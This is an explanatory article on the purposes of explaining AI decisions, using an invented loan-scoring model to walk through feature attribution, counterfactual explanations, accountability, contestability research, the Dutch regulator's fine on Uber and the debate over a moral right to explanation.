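# Purposes of explaining AI systems: accountability, fairness, technical performance and societal impact

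## What an explanation of an AI decision is

An explanation of an AI decision is information that helps a particular person understand why an AI system produced an output, or how the system behaves in general. Banks, courts, employers and advertisers use AI systems to rank people, set prices and choose between actions. Many of these systems are too complicated for anyone to understand by reading them. The research field that tries to explain them is called explainable AI, or XAI. Although the name is fairly new, a medical program called MYCIN could list the hand-written rules behind a diagnosis as early as the 1970s.

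People want explanations for at least four purposes. The first is accountability, a relation in which one party must explain and justify its conduct to another that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. The second is fairness, or whether a system treats some individuals or groups worse than others without good reason. The third is technical performance, since developers need to find and fix a model's errors. The fourth is societal impact, the overall effect of using a system, including on people who are not party to any single decision.

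### Models, scores and decisions

A trained model is a mathematical function that a computer has fitted to past examples. A lender might start with records of old loans, each showing the borrower's income, payment history and whether they repaid or defaulted. Training adjusts the numbers inside the function, called parameters, until its outputs match those outcomes as closely as possible. The model then takes a new applicant's details, called inputs or features, and produces a number called the score.

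To turn a model's score into a decision, somebody has to choose a cut-off, and other rules may apply as well. In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) distinguish the model from the AI system around it, which may combine several models and usually adds business rules such as black lists. A lender could turn down an applicant with an excellent score because of a rule separate from the model.

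Here is an invented loan model, small enough to check by hand:

Score = 50 + 5 × income (in units of €10,000) − 10 × missed payments − 2 × default rate in the applicant's postcode (in per cent)

The lender approves anyone who scores 55 or more. One applicant earns €30,000, has missed one payment and lives in a postcode where 5% of borrowers default. The score is 50 + 15 − 10 − 10 = 45, so the lender refuses the loan.

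Most models in use can't be read this way. In the loan formula, each input enters once, through one number that gives its whole effect. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) points out that this isn't true of tree ensembles (many small yes/no decision diagrams whose outputs the computer combines) or deep neural networks (many layers of simple calculations). Each step is still plain arithmetic, but there are far too many steps to follow, and the effect of income may depend on thirty other inputs, so no single parameter shows what income does.

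A model that people cannot understand is called a black box. Some models are black boxes because they are too complex, but Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, also counts models that a company keeps secret. Publishing a secret model would not make it any less complex. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, treat opacity as relative to the person, so a model may be clear to its developers and opaque to everyone else. The loan formula, for example, is transparent to the lender's analyst but as opaque as a neural network to an applicant who never sees it.

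*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) describes boosted tree ensembles as the standard choice for accurate credit scorecards. Each new tree in the ensemble corrects the errors of those before it, and lenders often pair the ensemble with a separate explanation method. Logistic regression, a close relative of the loan formula, remains a reference model for regulators and industry. In the paper's comparison of 33 methods, the best average results came from a newer type, the tabular foundation model, a neural network that its makers train in advance on large collections of synthetic tables. The lender supplies its past loans together with the new application, and the network outputs a prediction without further training. The network's parameters are therefore the same for every lender, so even understanding them perfectly would reveal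 nothing about one lender's borrowers.

### Four things that may need explaining

People who ask for an explanation don't all want the same thing explained. In *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Mittelstadt imagines a person whom a criminal risk scoring system has rated high risk. That person could ask why they got the rating, how the model was trained and on which data, or why its use is morally or legally justified.

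The refused applicant's narrowest question is why the model gave them a score of 45. A local explanation answers this kind of question about a single output. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour over all inputs, for instance that every missed payment lowers the score by ten points for any applicant. Other questions concern how the lender built the model, such as where the −2 for postcodes came from, which old loans went into the data, and who chose 55. Mittelstadt calls this kind of information, about the people and institutions behind a system and the processes they followed, transparency.

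An explanation may also concern the organisation's decision to use the model at all. For example, someone may ask why a lender should judge anyone by whether their neighbours repay. The answer is a justification, meaning reasons why a decision or the use of a model is right or permitted. Showing how the score was calculated does not provide those reasons. A lender can describe exactly how the postcode lowered the score without answering the objection to using postcodes.

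An explanation of a model's decision can also be confused with an explanation of the world outside the model. Martens and colleagues note that "Why did the system deny me credit" and "why am I not credit-worthy" are different questions. The loan model deducts points for the postcode because defaults there were common in past data. That doesn't mean living there makes anyone less likely to repay. Moving house could well raise the applicant's score, but it wouldn't necessarily make them a more reliable borrower.

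### Interpretable models

The most direct approach is to use an interpretable model, which needs no separate explanation because it is simple enough for a trained person to follow from input to output. Rudin says no single definition of interpretability fits every field, but that the builder usually constrains the model's form, for example by allowing only a few inputs or by requiring that the score never falls as income rises.

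Researchers disagree about how much accuracy this sacrifices. Rudin argues that with structured data and meaningful features there is often no significant difference between complex and simple models, and in 2018 she had not yet found a high-stakes application that needed a black box. The credit results of Baesens and colleagues only partly support this. Their main measure for default prediction, the AUC, is the probability that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid, so 0.5 is no better than chance. With 750 observations, logistic regression scored 0.673 and CatBoost, a boosted tree method, scored almost the same, at 0.677. In a separate test on six datasets, with a default rate of 15%, logistic regression scored 0.716, CatBoost 0.770 and the foundation model TabPFN-3 0.783. When the researchers removed defaults to lower the rate to 0.25%, logistic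 regression scored slightly higher than CatBoost (0.689 against 0.683), but TabPFN-3 still scored higher than both, at 0.718.

So on some credit data, choosing a readable model means less accurate predictions, at least if that model is logistic regression. But there are other readable models. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets. On tasks that involve predicting a quantity, the best performers were explainable boosting machines, which add up a separate curve for each input, and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data. Both are much more flexible than a straight-line scorecard.

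### Feature attribution

When people cannot read a model directly, researchers use a separate method to produce an explanation after the fact, called a post-hoc explanation. Its faithfulness is how closely it matches what the model computes. The most popular kind of post-hoc explanation, feature attribution, divides the model's output into amounts credited to each input.

The best-known method is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built on a rule from game theory called the Shapley value. Chen and colleagues illustrate the rule with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. To find one employee's share, take every possible group of the others, see how much profit rises when this employee joins, and average the increases. In a model the inputs take the place of employees and the output takes the place of profit:

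$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|D|-|S|-1)!}{|D|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here φᵢ is the amount credited to input i, and D is the set of all inputs. S is a group of inputs that leaves out i, and the sum runs over every such group, including the empty one. v(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in S are known, so the square bracket is the change in output when i becomes known too. The fraction weights each change by the probability that exactly the inputs in S come before i when all the inputs are put in random order. With three inputs, the weight is 1/3 for the empty group, 1/6 for each group of one and 1/3 for the group of two.

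A model can't run with an input missing, so the method has to fill in a value for each unknown one. The simplest choice for the loan model is the average applicant, who earns €40,000, has 0.5 missed payments, lives in a postcode with a 3% default rate and scores 59. Lundberg and Lee show that for a linear model with independent inputs, the formula then simplifies to weight × (value − average).

| Input | Weight | Applicant | Average | Attribution |
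|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (€10,000) | +5 | 3 | 4 | −5 |
| Missed payments | −10 | 1 | 0.5 | −5 |
| Postcode default rate (%) | −2 | 5 | 3 | −4 |
| Score | | 45 | 59 | −14 |

The order in which inputs become known does not matter here, because each input has the same effect whatever the others are. But suppose the model deducted six more points from anyone with both an income under €35,000 and at least one missed payment. The deduction would appear only once both facts were known, so a method that used one fixed order would assign all six points to whichever came later. The Shapley average would assign three to each. Income and missed payments would then each contribute −8, the postcode would still contribute −4, and the score would be 39.

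The case for this rule over others is that only the Shapley value satisfies all four properties given in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026). The amounts add up to the gap between this output and the average one (−14 here). Inputs that contribute equally get equal amounts. An input that never changes the output gets zero. If a model is the sum of two others, each input's amount is the sum of its amounts in those two models.

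The method is less settled than this suggests, because the stand-in values are still a matter of choice, and Chen and colleagues warn that they heavily influence the result. If zero stands in for every input, the starting point becomes 50, and the attributions become +15 for income, −10 for the missed payment and −10 for the postcode. The model and the applicant are the same, but income, which previously counted against the applicant, is now the only input in their favour. Both sets of figures are correct. The first compares the applicant with an average person, and the second compares them with someone who has no income, no missed payments and a postcode without defaults.

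Software can also fill the gaps with values that are likely given the known inputs. Credit then spreads to correlated inputs, including ones the model doesn't use. The number of groups doubles with every added input (8 for three inputs, over a billion for thirty), so programs usually estimate the sum or exploit the structure of a particular type of model.

LIME, the other common method, generates artificial cases close to the applicant's, runs the model on them, and fits a simple linear model to the results. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, compare such approximations to Newtonian physics, which engineers can rely on within known limits. Someone given the approximation without being told its limits may be misled.

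### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes which changes to the inputs would have changed the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed using such explanations for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. In their example, a person was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have got it on £45,000. The explanation reveals nothing about the model's internal logic, and a layperson can understand it without knowing that logic.

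The refused applicant in the invented example is ten points short. With no missed payment, the score would have been 55, which is the cut-off. With an income of €50,000, it would also have been 55. Each statement is a complete and true counterfactual, but neither follows from the attributions, because they measure distance from the average applicant rather than from the cut-off. The attribution for income is −5, so raising income to the average of €40,000 would bring the score only to 50, and the lender would still refuse.

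Wachter and colleagues define the ideal counterfactual as the smallest change that gives the other result. They leave open how to measure change, so their definition doesn't settle whether the lender should cite the missed payment or the €20,000 a year in income. They also suggest that several counterfactuals may be more useful than one, with attention to what the person can actually alter. An applicant can't undo a missed payment, but if the record is wrong, that counterfactual shows them what to dispute (contestability). The one about income shows them a way to get a better decision later (recourse). A postcode with no defaults would also bring the score to 55, but telling the applicant this would be of little use.

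### Documentation and the study of internal workings

Attributions and counterfactuals don't show where a model came from, so people rely on documentation for that. Mittelstadt describes standard forms for datasets, which record how the data were collected and cleaned and what gaps remain, and model cards, which set out a model's intended uses and how its performance varies between groups of people. Algorithmic impact assessments go further. Before buying a system, a public agency considers how it might affect fairness and how outside researchers could track the results. Someone who wanted to know where the loan model's postcode term came from would look in documents like these.

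At the other extreme is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how the components of a neural network together produce its output. Researchers look for patterns of internal activity that correspond to a concept, and some alter the activity to see whether the output changes. A successful account would be faithful in a way that a fitted approximation is not. As Afroogh and colleagues note, it may also be complex, so it would mainly suit specialists. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, can also produce written explanations of their own answers. These explanations are easy to read, but they are outputs of the same model, and their fluency is not evidence that they accurately describe how the model reached its answer.

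### Who is asking

None of these kinds of explanation is best in general, because an explanation answers somebody's question. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2018) reviewed over 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and found that people's why-questions are contrastive, meaning that they ask why one thing happened rather than another, even if the alternative is unsaid. Attributions can answer "Why 45 rather than the usual 59?", while a counterfactual can answer "Why a refusal rather than a loan?" Miller also found that people expect one or two causes, not the full set, and that a good explainer chooses them based on what the listener already believes.

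An explanation can be correct and still fail its audience. Mittelstadt distinguishes whether an explanation is true and complete from whether it gives a particular audience the information it needs. A complete account may help a developer debug the model but be useless to an applicant who wants to know what counted most. Buchholz (2022), in *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a method is suitable only relative to what it should explain, to whom and for what goal. In a credit example from Martens and colleagues, a rejected applicant receives a SHAP list of the top 100 features, even though $200 more income would have been enough for approval.

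## Accountability: answering for a decision to those who may judge it

People may ask why a lender refused a loan in order to judge whether it acted properly, and to make it put things right if it didn't. This is the purpose of accountability. In political speech, "accountability" often means little more than good behaviour by powerful people, so it can be hard to tell whether anyone is accountable. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, uses the word more narrowly, for a relationship in which an actor has to answer to a forum for its conduct.

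The actor may be an official or an organisation, and the forum may be a superior, a court, a parliament, an auditor or a journalist. Bovens, who studies public administration, divides their dealings into three stages. The actor must tell the forum what it did and, especially after a failure, explain and justify it. The forum then questions the information or the actor's conduct. Finally, the forum passes judgement, which may lead to a fine, a resignation, a blocked decision or damaging publicity. The forum doesn't have to impose these consequences itself. Many audit offices, for example, can only expose mismanagement and leave parliament to act on it. But consequences must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only volunteering information.

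In the loan example, the actor is the lender. A model can't be the actor because it has no obligations and nothing to lose. The forum might be a court or a regulator. The refused applicant is the decision subject, the person the decision is about. Applicants can complain and ask questions, but they usually need a more powerful forum to make the lender change anything.

### Transparency, liability and traceability

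A lender that published its whole loan formula would be transparent, but it would be accountable only if a particular body could question it about the formula and act on the answers. Bovens treats openness as an important prerequisite for accountability because it may give a forum the information it needs. He also separates accountability from consultation. A lender that asks its customers for their views before building a model lets them influence a future decision, whereas accountability concerns what the lender has already done.

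Legal liability, the duty to pay compensation or accept a penalty, can exist without any account of the decision. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez and Kortz, 2017) gives the example of strict liability, which depends only on whether the defendant caused the injury. Under US product law, someone hurt by a badly designed product can recover damages without a court asking how the manufacturer chose the design. People can also have to answer for a decision without being legally liable, as when a minister resigns over a failure that broke no law.

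Traceability is the ability to reconstruct afterwards what a system did. Doshi-Velez and Kortz point out that a doctor sued by a patient can usually give the reasons for a diagnosis months later. An AI system keeps no record of how it reached a decision unless its designers make it store its inputs, intermediate steps and outputs. If the lender has deleted the applicant's data, nobody can test whether the postcode made the difference. Good records make it possible to explain the decision but don't oblige the lender to do so.

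### When the law asks people for reasons

People don't demand reasons for every decision, because giving them takes time. Doshi-Velez and Kortz, lead authors for a Harvard working group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, find that society thinks a decision-maker owes an explanation when three conditions are met. First, the decision must have affected someone else. An investor who loses a client's money may well owe the client an explanation, but nobody is owed one if the investor loses only their own. Second, knowing whether the decision was a mistake must have some value, usually because somebody could then pay compensation or decide better next time. Third, there must be some reason to suspect an error. The inputs may look wrong, as when a surgeon postpones an operation because of the phase of the moon. The outcome may be baffling, or the decision-maker may have had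 a motive to cheat. These conditions are matters of degree, so a grave injury can justify a demand for reasons even when the grounds for suspicion are fairly weak.

US law requires explanations for some decisions but not others. A judge who hands down a criminal sentence must explain it, so that the defendant can detect and challenge errors. A jury doesn't have to explain why it believed a witness, although its verdict may matter just as much. One defence of this exception is that jurors who had to answer to the public might choose popular verdicts over legally correct ones. Government agencies must publicly explain a new policy, but courts then presume that individual decisions under it are correct. In most discrimination cases, the person complaining must produce some evidence of intentional bias before the other side has to explain itself. In areas such as housing and employment, statistics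 showing that a process disproportionately excludes a group can be enough to require an explanation.

Where the law does require reasons, Doshi-Velez and Kortz find that their content is fairly consistent. People want to know what the main factors were, whether changing one of them would have changed the decision, or why two similar cases came out differently. A lender can answer all of these questions by changing a model's inputs and watching the output, without understanding or publishing the model's inner workings. The working group therefore recommended holding AI systems to roughly the same standard as people for now, so that an organisation would have to explain an automated decision wherever the law would require a person to explain it.

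### The argument from accountability

The case for explaining AI systems on these grounds can be set out in four premises:

1. An organisation must answer for decisions that seriously affect other people.
2. A forum can't judge such a decision without knowing the reasons for it.
3. If the organisation used a model to decide, an explanation of the model supplies those reasons.
4. The forum can act on what it learns.

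If all four are true, organisations should be able to explain the models they use for serious decisions.

The duty to answer for serious decisions is the least controversial of these, although it has exceptions, such as juries, which usually don't have to explain their verdicts. The duty still applies when an organisation automates its decisions. If it didn't, Doshi-Velez and Kortz warn, decision-makers who are legally accountable today could avoid accountability by blaming their software.

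A forum may not always need reasons. A court applying strict liability, for example, doesn't. Doshi-Velez and Kortz describe two ways to judge a system without explaining its decisions. One is its record. If an automatic landing system has fewer safety incidents than human pilots, that is a good argument for using it. The other is mathematical proof, which is why people can trust encryption, though few real problems are precise enough for such proofs. However, a good record can't establish who was at fault in a particular case. Even if a lender's model is right 95% of the time, that doesn't show whether a particular applicant is among the other 5%.

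Members of the public make much the same distinction. Woodruff, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *A cold, technical decision-maker*, ran five three-hour workshops with 60 people in Finland, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. They presented imaginary systems for diagnosing strokes, screening job applicants, scoring credit and law enforcement, which differed mainly in accuracy and in whether they offered explanation, appeal or oversight. Several participants worried about being among the 5% a system got wrong, and some thought any appeal would have to be based on an explanation. Others were content without one if the system was accurate enough, or if the facts were plain, as with a photograph of a car running a red light. One American preferred the most accurate credit system even though it gave only a score, provided they could still appeal and discuss the result with someone.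 These answers suggest that some people value an explanation mostly for what it lets them do, though the sample was small and the situations were hypothetical.

### Does explaining the model supply the reasons?

Suppose the forum does need reasons, and the lender gives the applicant a counterfactual or a LIME explanation. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that this generally would not show whether the lender should reverse the refusal. Their argument depends on what counts as a correct decision, which they define in two ways.

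A lender wants to lend to people who will repay. Let y be 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if not. The normatively correct decision is to approve exactly when y = 1. "Normative" here refers to the lender's own principle, which may or may not be a morally good one. Since nobody can observe y in advance, the lender has to rely on the applicant's features, x. Let p(x) be the true probability that someone with those features repays, and let τ be the lowest probability the lender is willing to accept. The epistemically correct decision is then

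$$d(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } p(x) > \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where 1 means approval. The lender doesn't know p(x) either. It has a model's estimate of the probability, and it has the features in its files, which may contain mistakes. The actual decision comes from comparing that estimate with τ.

For example, suppose a lender approves anyone whose chance of repaying is above 90%. Among people with the same features as one applicant, 93% repay, but the model estimates 88%, so the lender refuses the applicant. The refusal is epistemically incorrect, but if this applicant would have lost their job and defaulted, it is normatively correct by luck.

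Freiesleben and colleagues call a decision normatively or epistemically contestable when it is incorrect in that sense. They add two weaker findings about the model's behaviour for people with similar features.

| Level | What it means | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The lender misjudged whether this applicant would repay | Overruling evidence |
| Epistemic contestability | The lender's decision differs from what this applicant's features warrant | Incorrect feature values, predictive multiplicity |
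| Somewhere contestability | The lender would make an epistemically incorrect decision about someone with similar features | A counterfactual or an Anchors explanation that conflicts with a correct intuition |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is wrong for someone with similar features | A LIME explanation that conflicts with a correct intuition |

The lower two levels don't justify a reversal, since most models are wrong about some people. Yet Freiesleben and colleagues show that common explanation methods reach only these levels, even when aided by sound human intuitions.

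Counterfactuals can conflict with the intuition that very similar people should get the same decision. Suppose a lender refuses an applicant earning €30,000 and tells them that €30,100 would have been enough. If the intuition holds here, the lender must be wrong about one of the two cases, but the mistake may be accepting the imaginary applicant with €30,100 rather than refusing the real one. The intuition isn't always right, and any cut-off will separate some people who are nearly alike. Freiesleben and colleagues mention two almost identical applicants, aged 17 and 18, only one of whom can legally sign the contract.

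A LIME explanation can conflict with the intuition that a certain input should only push the decision one way. An applicant might discover that asking for a larger loan would have raised their estimated chance of repaying, which seems backwards. If LIME's approximation is close enough to the model, and the intuition is correct, some of the model's estimates for similar applications must be wrong. Those estimates may still be on the right side of the lender's cut-off. For example, the true chance of repaying might be 60% for a small loan and 55% for a larger one, while the model estimates 58% and 62%. The model has the direction wrong, but a lender that requires 90% should refuse both loans anyway.

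The Anchors method looks for a simple condition, such as two or more missed payments, under which the decision almost always stays the same for cases close to the applicant's. This condition can conflict with a belief about what should be sufficient for a loan, such as a very high salary. If enough nearby cases meet both conditions, at least some of the decisions in those cases are wrong, but Freiesleben and colleagues again give a counterexample in which the challenged decision is correct.

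They did not test every method. They expect the same result for others, including mechanistic interpretability, but haven't proved it. Even so, the result is a serious problem for the argument from accountability. A forum can have an explanation that is perfectly faithful to the model and still not know whether the decision was right, because that also depends on the applicant and the world.

### Evidence that does warrant a reversal

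Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can oblige a lender, by its own standards, to change a decision. The simplest is evidence that the lender had incorrect information. If the missed payment in the refused applicant's file belongs to someone else with the same name, the correct score reaches the cut-off and the lender should approve the loan. Applicants need to see the data about them to find such errors, and to try corrected values in the model to learn whether an error affected the decision. A lender could reply that the model might be wrong about the corrected data too, but it would then be questioning the model it relies on.

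The second kind is predictive multiplicity, which means that equally good models disagree about the same person. Training involves many arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers it starts from. Suppose the lender trains 100 models by the same process, varying only these choices, and all perform well enough to use. For one applicant, 60 models lead to a refusal and 40 to an approval. Only one of those decisions can be epistemically correct, so at least 40 of the models are wrong. A model drawn at random from this process therefore has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about this applicant. In general, the minimum chance of error is the smaller of the two shares, assuming that the applicant's data are accurate.

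This is a useful measure of how arbitrary the result was, but it is weaker than the other kinds of evidence. The 40% describes the lender's way of producing models, not the probability that this particular refusal was wrong. If most of the models produce a refusal, the applicant can't show from the split alone that approval is the correct decision. Freiesleben and colleagues also don't say how large the minority has to be before the lender should give way, though a split of 99 to 1 is surely not enough.

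Overruling evidence, the third kind, concerns facts that the model didn't use. A student flagged for cheating by software might produce handwritten notes and a version history showing how they wrote the essay. The accusation may have been reasonable given the information the software had, but unreasonable given everything now known. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, for an ideal predictor, adding information never increases the expected number of normatively incorrect decisions. Real organisations don't have an ideal predictor that can take in any new fact, so the roles switch, and the student has to explain to the school why the notes matter.

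All this is more expensive than printing a counterfactual at the bottom of a refusal letter. The lender has to train many models, open its own to queries, and pay someone to read what applicants send in. Freiesleben and colleagues accept these costs, and say it may be questionable whether an organisation should automate a decision at all if it can't support a real challenge to it. They add that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, arguably gives people a right to such evidence already, though it includes very little detail about how contesting a decision should work.

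Their framework holds lenders to their own principles but takes those principles as given, which is an important limit for accountability. An applicant who thinks nobody should lose points for their neighbours' defaults could agree that the refusal was epistemically correct and still object to it.

### Justification, recourse and contestability

Objections of that kind belong to justification, one of the three purposes for which people seek explanations according to *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026).

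| | Justification | Recourse | Contestability |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it concerns | Use of the model for everyone | One person's future decision | One person's past decision |
| What the person assumes | Experts have checked the model | The decision was unproblematic | The decision was wrong |
| What it calls for | Evidence that the model is reliable and its use legitimate | Advice on changes the person can make | Grounds for demanding that the organisation revoke the decision |

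The burden of proof differs as well. Developers and deployers (the organisations that use a system to make decisions) have to show that a model is reliable, because ordinary people can't be expected to check this. But a decision subject who contests a decision has to find the error themselves. The organisation may prefer that they don't, since it could lose trust or money. A later section covers explanations under such conflicts of interest.

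Information that is good for recourse is often bad for contesting a decision, and vice versa. The counterfactual about the postcode is poor advice for the refused applicant, but it is what they need to argue that the lender shouldn't use postcodes. For this reason Huang and Grote reject the common practice of giving only the counterfactual with the smallest change. They would let people rely on any true counterfactual in which the changed input is one the organisation shouldn't use. There may be many to check, because characteristics can matter in combination. A candidate could be refused an interview that she would have got as a white man, but not if only her sex or only her race had been different. Ten such characteristics give 1,023 combinations.

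Other errors are difficult to find with counterfactuals. Huang and Grote imagine Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because its record of her debt-to-income ratio is out of date. A counterfactual would help only if it happened to mention that ratio. Showing her the file would be simpler and more certain. They also imagine Yaojun, whom a hospital's model puts at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan. Veganism is usually linked to fatigue through a lack of iron, but Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder whose patients tend to have too much. The counterfactual "if you were not vegan" would let him object if he knew enough medicine to see why the link didn't apply to him.

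Huang and Grote are nevertheless more hopeful about counterfactuals than Freiesleben and colleagues, partly because they require less evidence. They distinguish an overturn standard, which requires enough evidence to reverse the decision, from a triggering standard, which requires enough to start a review, and they use the second. A strange counterfactual that proves only an error in a nearby case might meet the triggering standard, if the reviewer then looks at the applicant's own case. But nearly every model makes some errors, so a forum that opened a review for each one would review almost everything.

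Huang and Grote's main proposal is to let people ask the model several questions of their own. An applicant could ask what would have happened without the missed payment, then with another postcode, then with both changed. This takes the choice of counterfactual away from the organisation and uses things that only the applicant knows. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend similar access for testing corrected data. The number of questions would need a limit, because with enough answers someone could reconstruct the model or infer private facts about others. Since many people wouldn't know what to ask, Huang and Grote suggest that case workers with legal, statistical and subject knowledge help them. This is plausible, but they haven't tested it, and case workers cost far more than software.

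### Can the forum act? The Uber fine

Even conclusive evidence has no effect if the forum has no power to act on it. A recent European case shows that a forum can have considerable power but can act slowly. In a decision dated 17 August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined the ride-hailing company Uber €824,990,000 for using software to cut off drivers' accounts. The French authority, CNIL, worked with its Dutch counterpart on the case and reports the amount in its statement *Automated decisions* (2026).

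Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's systems monitored drivers' behavior and passenger ratings. *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (Sterling, 2026) reports that Uber temporarily suspended some drivers when its software flagged possible fraud, such as apparent detours to raise the fare. The Dutch regulator also found that software sometimes permanently removed drivers with low ratings. The GDPR generally forbids making decisions that seriously affect people without meaningful human involvement, and it requires a way to challenge such decisions. Uber denies that it ever automated permanent removals and says that its suspensions were usually brief and that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021.

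The second finding was that Uber had told drivers too little about the reasons, so they couldn't properly understand or challenge what had happened to them, according to a spokesman for the authority quoted in *Uber fined €825m by Dutch privacy watchdog over driver-account deactivations* (Newman, 2026). This supports the premise that people need reasons to contest a decision.

To establish that no human took part, however, the authority had to know how Uber organised its decisions. It didn't have to know how the software calculated a suspicion of fraud, or whether any given driver had cheated, so the finding about automation has little to do with explaining a model. Even a perfect explanation of each score would not have made the arrangement lawful. In Bovens's terms, the authority was judging the company's conduct, and the relevant facts were mostly about the company.

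The case also shows how much has to happen before a forum acts. One driver, Brahim Ben Ali, lost his account in 2019 and collected testimony from about 170 others, as TechRepublic's *Uber Fined $966M* recounts. A French human rights organisation complained on the drivers' behalf in 2020, and a Swiss digital-rights group helped them seek data about the decisions. The fine came six years after the complaint and doesn't compensate the drivers, for whom the Swiss group is preparing a separate lawsuit. Uber has appealed, and PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) cites an analysis finding that courts had annulled, or companies were contesting, close to 40% of the value of all announced GDPR fines. The same article reports a survey in which nearly two in five Dutch residents didn't know they could ask for a human to intervene in an automated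 decision.

Adding a human reviewer would not necessarily solve the problem. In draft guidance from 2025, the Dutch authority said that reviewers must have real power to overrule the software and must use it when they should. Reviewers need some idea of what produced a score to overrule it sensibly, so explanations may matter more here than in the original complaint. PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026) describes the authority's 31-page draft guidance on what organisations must tell the people affected.

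### Is there a moral right to an explanation?

Philosophers disagree about whether people would be entitled to explanations if no law required them. The best-known argument that they would be is in Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2021). It starts from the view that people have a right when they share an important interest, something regularly threatens that interest, and a constraint on decision-makers is necessary to protect it and imposes a tolerable burden. The interest here is informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent your own interests and values to those who decide about you and to adapt your behaviour to the rules they apply. It matters most in hierarchical institutions that people can't simply leave, such as the labour market or the welfare system.

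Opaque decisions threaten this interest because someone who doesn't know the rules can't plan around them or point out that an official has misapplied them. Vredenburgh concludes that people have a right to rule-based explanations, both causal (how the rules led to this decision) and normative (why the rules are justified). In the loan example, the applicant could ask how the postcode lowered the score and why the lender considers postcodes at all. This right therefore covers much more than the output of SHAP or LIME.

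Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, objects that the moral reasons for wanting explanations call for something difficult or impossible to get from an automated system. Asking for someone's reasons treats them as a rational being who acts on reasons, and software isn't one. In a passage quoted on downes.ca, Taylor compares asking software for its reasons to asking a cloud why it rained. Taylor would instead judge automated decision-making by its outcomes.

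The comparison is a good objection to expecting a justification from the model itself, but a weaker one to requiring it from the organisation. Nobody chose the cloud, but people at the lender chose to use a model, which data to train it on and where to put the cut-off, and they can give their reasons. Sometimes the reasons will be weak. If the lender includes postcodes only because they predicted defaults in past data, it can say so, and the applicant and the regulator can judge that reason. Huang and Grote reply that judging by outcomes leaves individuals with no part to play. A lender could have excellent results overall and still have no justification to give an applicant it wrongly refused.

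Other objections concern what a right to explanation would demand of institutions. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, accept that explanations can sometimes serve important purposes, but argue that a general right to them is often unnecessary, unfeasible or badly targeted. Huang and Grote summarise the worry behind this kind of criticism as being that businesses, public authorities and even scientists don't normally reach the degree of transparency such a right would require. Zerilli and colleagues (2019) raised the related concern that people may be applying a double standard by asking more of algorithms than of human decision-makers. Doshi-Velez and Kortz cite psychological research showing that people are notoriously inaccurate about why they made a decision. Some participants in workshops by Woodruff and colleagues saw no need for an AI explanation where they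 wouldn't ask a person for one.

One reply is to accept the point and apply the same standard to people and AI systems, as Doshi-Velez and Kortz recommend. This would still require a good deal of explanation from AI systems, since the law already requires it of judges, agencies and employers in many situations. Some automated decisions would go unexplained, as jury verdicts do.

Human and automated decisions also differ in ways that can justify treating them differently. The law protects jurors from having to explain themselves because they might give in to public pressure, which doesn't affect a model. A model can also easily be rerun with one input changed, which isn't possible with a bank manager's decision. A German participant in the workshops observed that if every employer used the same AI system, it would make no difference whether you sent a hundred applications or a thousand, whereas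 someone whom one manager dislikes can try another. These differences suggest that it isn't always unfair to ask more of a widely used model than of a single official, though they don't show that every automated decision deserves an explanation.

It is harder to say whether the burden of explaining decisions is acceptable. Counterfactual explanations once seemed to avoid this problem because they are easy to generate and understand. But on Huang and Grote's analysis, people who want to contest a decision may need many of them, along with expert help. Explanations can also reveal trade secrets and help people game the system, which is easier for those who are already well off. Vredenburgh believes that the burden of protecting informed self-advocacy is tolerable. Huang and Grote leave open how much would be too much, but point out that the alternatives take away some of people's power to act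 for themselves.

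## Fairness: whether explanations reveal unjustified differences in treatment

Someone refused a loan may suspect that the lender treats people of their sex, race or nationality worse than others. One refusal can't confirm this, since the lender may be refusing similar applicants from every group. Many people hope an explanation would help. According to *Beyond XAI* (2023), 26 of 28 sets of AI principles that address explainability also address fairness.

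Whether explanations can reveal unjustified differences in treatment depends on what "fairness" means, and the word has at least four uses. Group fairness is equality between groups in a measured rate, such as the approval or error rate. Procedural fairness concerns how an organisation decides about an individual, including whether it uses acceptable reasons, treats similar people alike and corrects its mistakes. Perceived fairness is whether people believe a decision was fair, which they can be wrong about. Explanations themselves can also be unfair, if they are accurate and useful for some groups but not for others.

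A system can be fair in one of these senses and unfair in another. A lender that chose borrowers by lottery would approve every group at about the same rate, but few applicants would call this a fair way to judge them.

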